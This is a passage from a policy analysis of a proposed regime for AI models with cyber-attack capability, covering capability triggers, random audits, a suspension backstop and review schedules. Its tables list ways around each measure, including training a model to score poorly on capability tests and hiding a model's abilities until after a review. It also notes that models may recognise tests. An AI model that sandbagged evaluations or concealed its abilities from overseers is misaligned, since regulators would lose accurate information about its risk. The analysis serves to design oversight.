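| Trigger drawn from several measures | A high score in a practice network, heavy use of computation or a confirmed break-in leads to stronger security and a delayed general release | Stay just below the computation limit or train the model to score poorly | The measures may all fail for the same reason |
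| Random audits | Inspectors arrive unannounced and examine test systems and their records | Move risky work to another company in the group | Short incidents escape notice |
| Outcome-based backstop | A regulator may suspend a system that has broken into outside computers, even if its developer followed every rule, and the developer pays for the damage up to a fixed sum | Dispute who caused the attack, or keep few assets in the liable company | Works only after some harm has occurred |
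| Limits on when rules may change | One review a year, with emergency tightening that lapses after 90 days | Rush releases before the review, or hide a model's abilities until after it | A bad rule can last for a year |
| Coping measures | Defenders get new models first, and charges based on each developer's risk pay for hospitals' updates and backups | Hospitals wait for the money, and developers understate their risk | The slowest hospitals remain exposed |

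The floor would apply to models of any size, because a badly isolated test can be dangerous even if the model took little computation to train. It would also apply during research, which would remove the uncertainty the Commission now faces. It would need few changes over time, because such tests need to be isolated regardless of which model is being tested.

The trigger has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose each of three independent measures misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones.

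| Measures needed to set off the duty | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

Any single measure should probably be enough to trigger a short delay, which would give defenders time to adapt. The regulator could then examine the model before deciding whether to extend the delay, so a false alarm would hold the developer back for weeks instead of years. If the measures are not independent, the trigger will miss dangerous models more often than the table implies. A model that recognises one test may recognise another, so computation and confirmed break-ins are useful additions even though neither measures ability well.

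Random audits would be best at finding problems that last. If inspectors visited on 12 random days a year and recognised any fault they saw, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding a test that stayed badly configured for 90 days. They would have only a 9 per cent chance of finding a three-day attack. Inspectors on loan from rival developers, like those who visit American nuclear plants, would know where to look, but the government would have to protect each company's secrets.

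Audits and triggers will miss some dangers, so the backstop lets the regulator suspend a system in response to harm, even if the developer followed every rule. A similar power accounted for most of the improvement in Xufeng He's simulation. The backstop also makes loopholes less valuable, since a developer that has found one can still lose the use of its system. A developer that followed the rules may reasonably object, so the regulator should have to justify the suspension in court within days.

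The yearly review gives developers some certainty, and the emergency power covers dangers that must be addressed sooner. An emergency rule lapses unless the regulator defends it again with new evidence. The regulator may relax a rule only at the yearly review, and only based on data that the companies did not supply. This makes lobbying for an early exemption pointless, but developers may have to follow an unnecessary restriction for months.

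People who favour revisable rules combined with preparation for harm would probably keep most of this regime. They might expand the annual review to cover whether the regulator is watching the right danger, and schedule a review of the floor too. Officials would need to imagine attacks that none of the three measures would reveal, and benefits that might be lost if a release is delayed, such as faster repair of old software.

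Those who put prevention first would turn the trigger into a licence. A developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it, or even before finishing its training, and the burden of proof would no longer fall on the regulator. Supporters of pacing would add a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. They would also object to using a confirmed break-in as one of the measures, because the first break-in could be irreversible.

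Advocates of resilience would move most of the money and staff to the last row. They might keep the isolation rule and a short delay for defenders, but would drop the computation measure, because cheaper training would soon make it useless or extend it to thousands of small developers. They would judge the regime by how many hospitals could keep working through an attack.

Supporters of simple, lasting rules would object to a regime with so many parts. They might keep the isolation rule, replace the three measures with one hard limit and guarantee it for longer than a year. They would find the suspension power hardest to accept, because a developer that has obeyed every rule could still have its system suspended. A precise legal definition of a break-in could make this easier for developers to accept, but they would also learn from it what they could do without triggering a suspension.
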